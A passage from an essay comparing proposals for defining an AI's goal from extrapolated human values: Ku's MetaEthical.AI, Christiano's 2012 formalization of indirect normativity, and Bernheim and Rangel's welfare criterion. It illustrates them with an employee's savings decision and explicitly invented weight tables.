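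Many algorithms may pass this test, as many did for the tiny network that computed XOR. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists further criteria for choosing among them. The algorithm should describe the brain's changes compactly and explain as much of the brain as possible. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its decisions should serve its goals. Philosophers call this preference for interpretations that make people reasonable *charity*.

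Charity helps with the mirror-image problem, the interpretation on which the employee always picks what she dislikes most. Her decisions would then not serve her goals, so the program would choose the opposite interpretation. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a sensible one. But it also favours the interpretation on which she wants to do exactly what she does and never errs. The program might reject that interpretation because nothing in her brain corresponds to a desire to do whatever she does. If something does, or if the criteria conflict in some other way, the result depends on how much rationality the programmer is willing to give up for a shorter or more faithful description.

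A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raises the related problem of who would find beliefs and desires a better explanation, since a being that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to mention them. The commenter would want to tell such a being to interpret people by people's own standards. Ku had already answered a similar worry by saying that physical states really are beliefs or desires when they play the right role. This gives the program something definite to look for, but Ku still had to specify the role.

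Once it has the algorithm, the program looks for the person's *higher-order* standards, which govern decisions about what to value and how to decide. For example, the employee may believe that she shouldn't let one bad day determine her future. Ku first tried to extract these standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The later version simulates every way in which the person might continue from the present. It combines the values of these future selves and gives a continuation more weight in three cases:

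- The person makes better decisions in it, by their own higher-order standards.
- It contains fewer changes in values that those standards did not produce. Ku calls this *agential identity* and expects it to exclude the effects of noise, bias and mere association.
- It is more likely to happen.

When several people are involved, the program also looks for a compromise between their values. One commenter pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the program would probably have to rank gambles as well.

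### Whether the weights remove the effect of circumstances

In the discussion of the 2019 summary, a commenter asked how Ku could recognise a distortion, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher-order standards don't govern. Under this definition, Ku doesn't have to decide whether fear, hunger or wine distorts a person's values.

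But Ku also conceded that the program has to simulate a person "in some specific circumstance or other and that brings its own influences". The requirement about distortion is meant to correct for those influences, but whether it succeeds depends on what the person's standards cover.

In one continuation of the employee's life, she visits her grandmother's cold flat and then favours the pension by 3. In the other, she stays at home and favours the cash by 2. The pension has the higher weighted score if the first continuation has more than 40 percent of the weight. The weights below are invented.

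| Her higher-order standard | Weight on the visit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "See hardship for yourself before you decide" | 75% | Pension |
| "Never decide when you are upset" | 25% | Cash |
| None that applies, and she visits one month in three | 33% | Cash |
| None that applies, and she visits every other month | 50% | Pension |

In the top two rows, the method does what Ku wants: the visit counts for as much as the employee thinks it should, and the researchers don't need a view about fear. In the bottom two rows, her standards don't determine the answer, so it depends on how likely each continuation is. A new bus timetable could then change the program's account of her values by changing those likelihoods. Ku could remove likelihood from the formula, but another rule would have to replace it, and equal weights would be no more neutral here than they were for Denny.

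Her standards may also vary with her circumstances, in which case the program would get different weights depending on the day it started from. Ku accepts that one can judge a higher-order standard only by another one or by itself. That may be enough when a person's standards support one another, but when they conflict, the program needs a way to decide which to follow.

The method also gives higher-order standards priority over everything else the person wants, which Ku expects to protect people from their biases. When asked about people who want to freeze their moral views because they seek status, Ku replied that such pressures are only one cause of what people believe, and that the program follows the paths on which they reason correctly. That works if the wish to stop reflecting conflicts with their deeper standards, but if the wish is itself one of those standards, the program would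 seem to have to respect it. The program might also treat Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim as something to correct, because it conflicts with his moral principles.

### Placing a simulated person in a chosen environment

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes a more direct approach. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out the right goal, instead of stating the goal itself. In Christiano's version, the process is a person thinking. Christiano does not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thinks it was the first exact description of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

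The online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* defines an AI's goal using a simulated person. A search through possible models finds one that explains data from scans of a person's brain. The definition places this simulated person in an environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they need. They eventually produce a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, because it can reason about what the person would probably do, just as people can.

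Christiano has to choose in advance whose brain to scan, what the person finds on arriving in the simulation, and how they report their answer. The scan fixes the moment from which the person starts, and he assumes that their answer counts, whatever it turns out to be. But he doesn't have to decide which part of the brain holds beliefs and which holds preferences, because the simulated person gives an answer. He also doesn't have to list the right moods, books or companions, because the person can arrange those.

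Critics worry about that freedom. One suggested that a person locked in a box for a hundred years to answer a single moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making the environment extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves or simulations of other people. He accepted that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, he expected to change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation.

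The critic answered that small early decisions about the environment could have large effects later, and that designing a whole world might change someone's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. The person might also create an attractive companion and put off the question forever. Another commenter thought it far too hard for one person to build a productive society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values, including the builder's, from drifting.

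Suppose the employee entered this environment to work out how much to save. If she arrived on the day she visited her grandmother, she might fill it with people who had known poverty, and a century of conversation with them could confirm her first impression. If she arrived after a good holiday, she might choose livelier people. She would have unlimited time and information in both cases, but her answers might still differ.

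Ku makes a similar criticism in the discussion of the *25 Min Talk*. Simulating a whole person preserves their biases as well as their reasoning, so the simulated people may stagnate, go slowly mad or turn into people with different values. Ku would rather identify the part of the mind that does normative reasoning and extrapolate only from that. But Ku found brains too messy for this and went back to simulating whole people, so the criticism also applies to MetaEthical.AI. Ku gives less weight to a continuation that goes wrong, while Christiano relies on the person to notice and correct the problem.

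One commenter preferred Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about what morality is. That seems right, but the proposal assumes more about the person. Someone who would be a poor judge of their own future selves is a bad choice for the simulation, and choosing a suitable person requires a view about what makes a judge good.

### How much each proposal answers and assumes

| Proposal | How complete the answer is | What someone has to assume |
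|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's criterion | Partial: options stay unranked if the person's choices between them conflict | What counts as a frame, and which frames merit deference |
| MetaEthical.AI | Meant to be complete | How to balance charity against fit, how to combine the weights, and that higher-order standards have priority |
| Christiano's formalization | As complete as the simulated person makes it | Whose brain to use, when to start and in what environment, and that the person's final answer counts |

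A proposal can be complete in theory but useless in practice. One critic of Christiano's proposal imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which only an enormous search could recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same answer, but an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't infer from it even that the person opposes torture. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is the only one of the three that researchers have applied to real decisions, and it needs only choices and some evidence about what people understood.

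Researchers with a simulated brain could also combine the proposals by running Christiano's procedure thousands of times, starting the employee on different days and in different environments, and keeping only the conclusions she reached in every run. They would still have to choose the range of days and environments, but they would learn how much the starting point within that range mattered. If she always decided to save something, that conclusion would not depend on the starting point. If she settled on 4 percent of her salary in some runs and 15 percent in others, the precise figure from any single run would mostly reflect the day it began.
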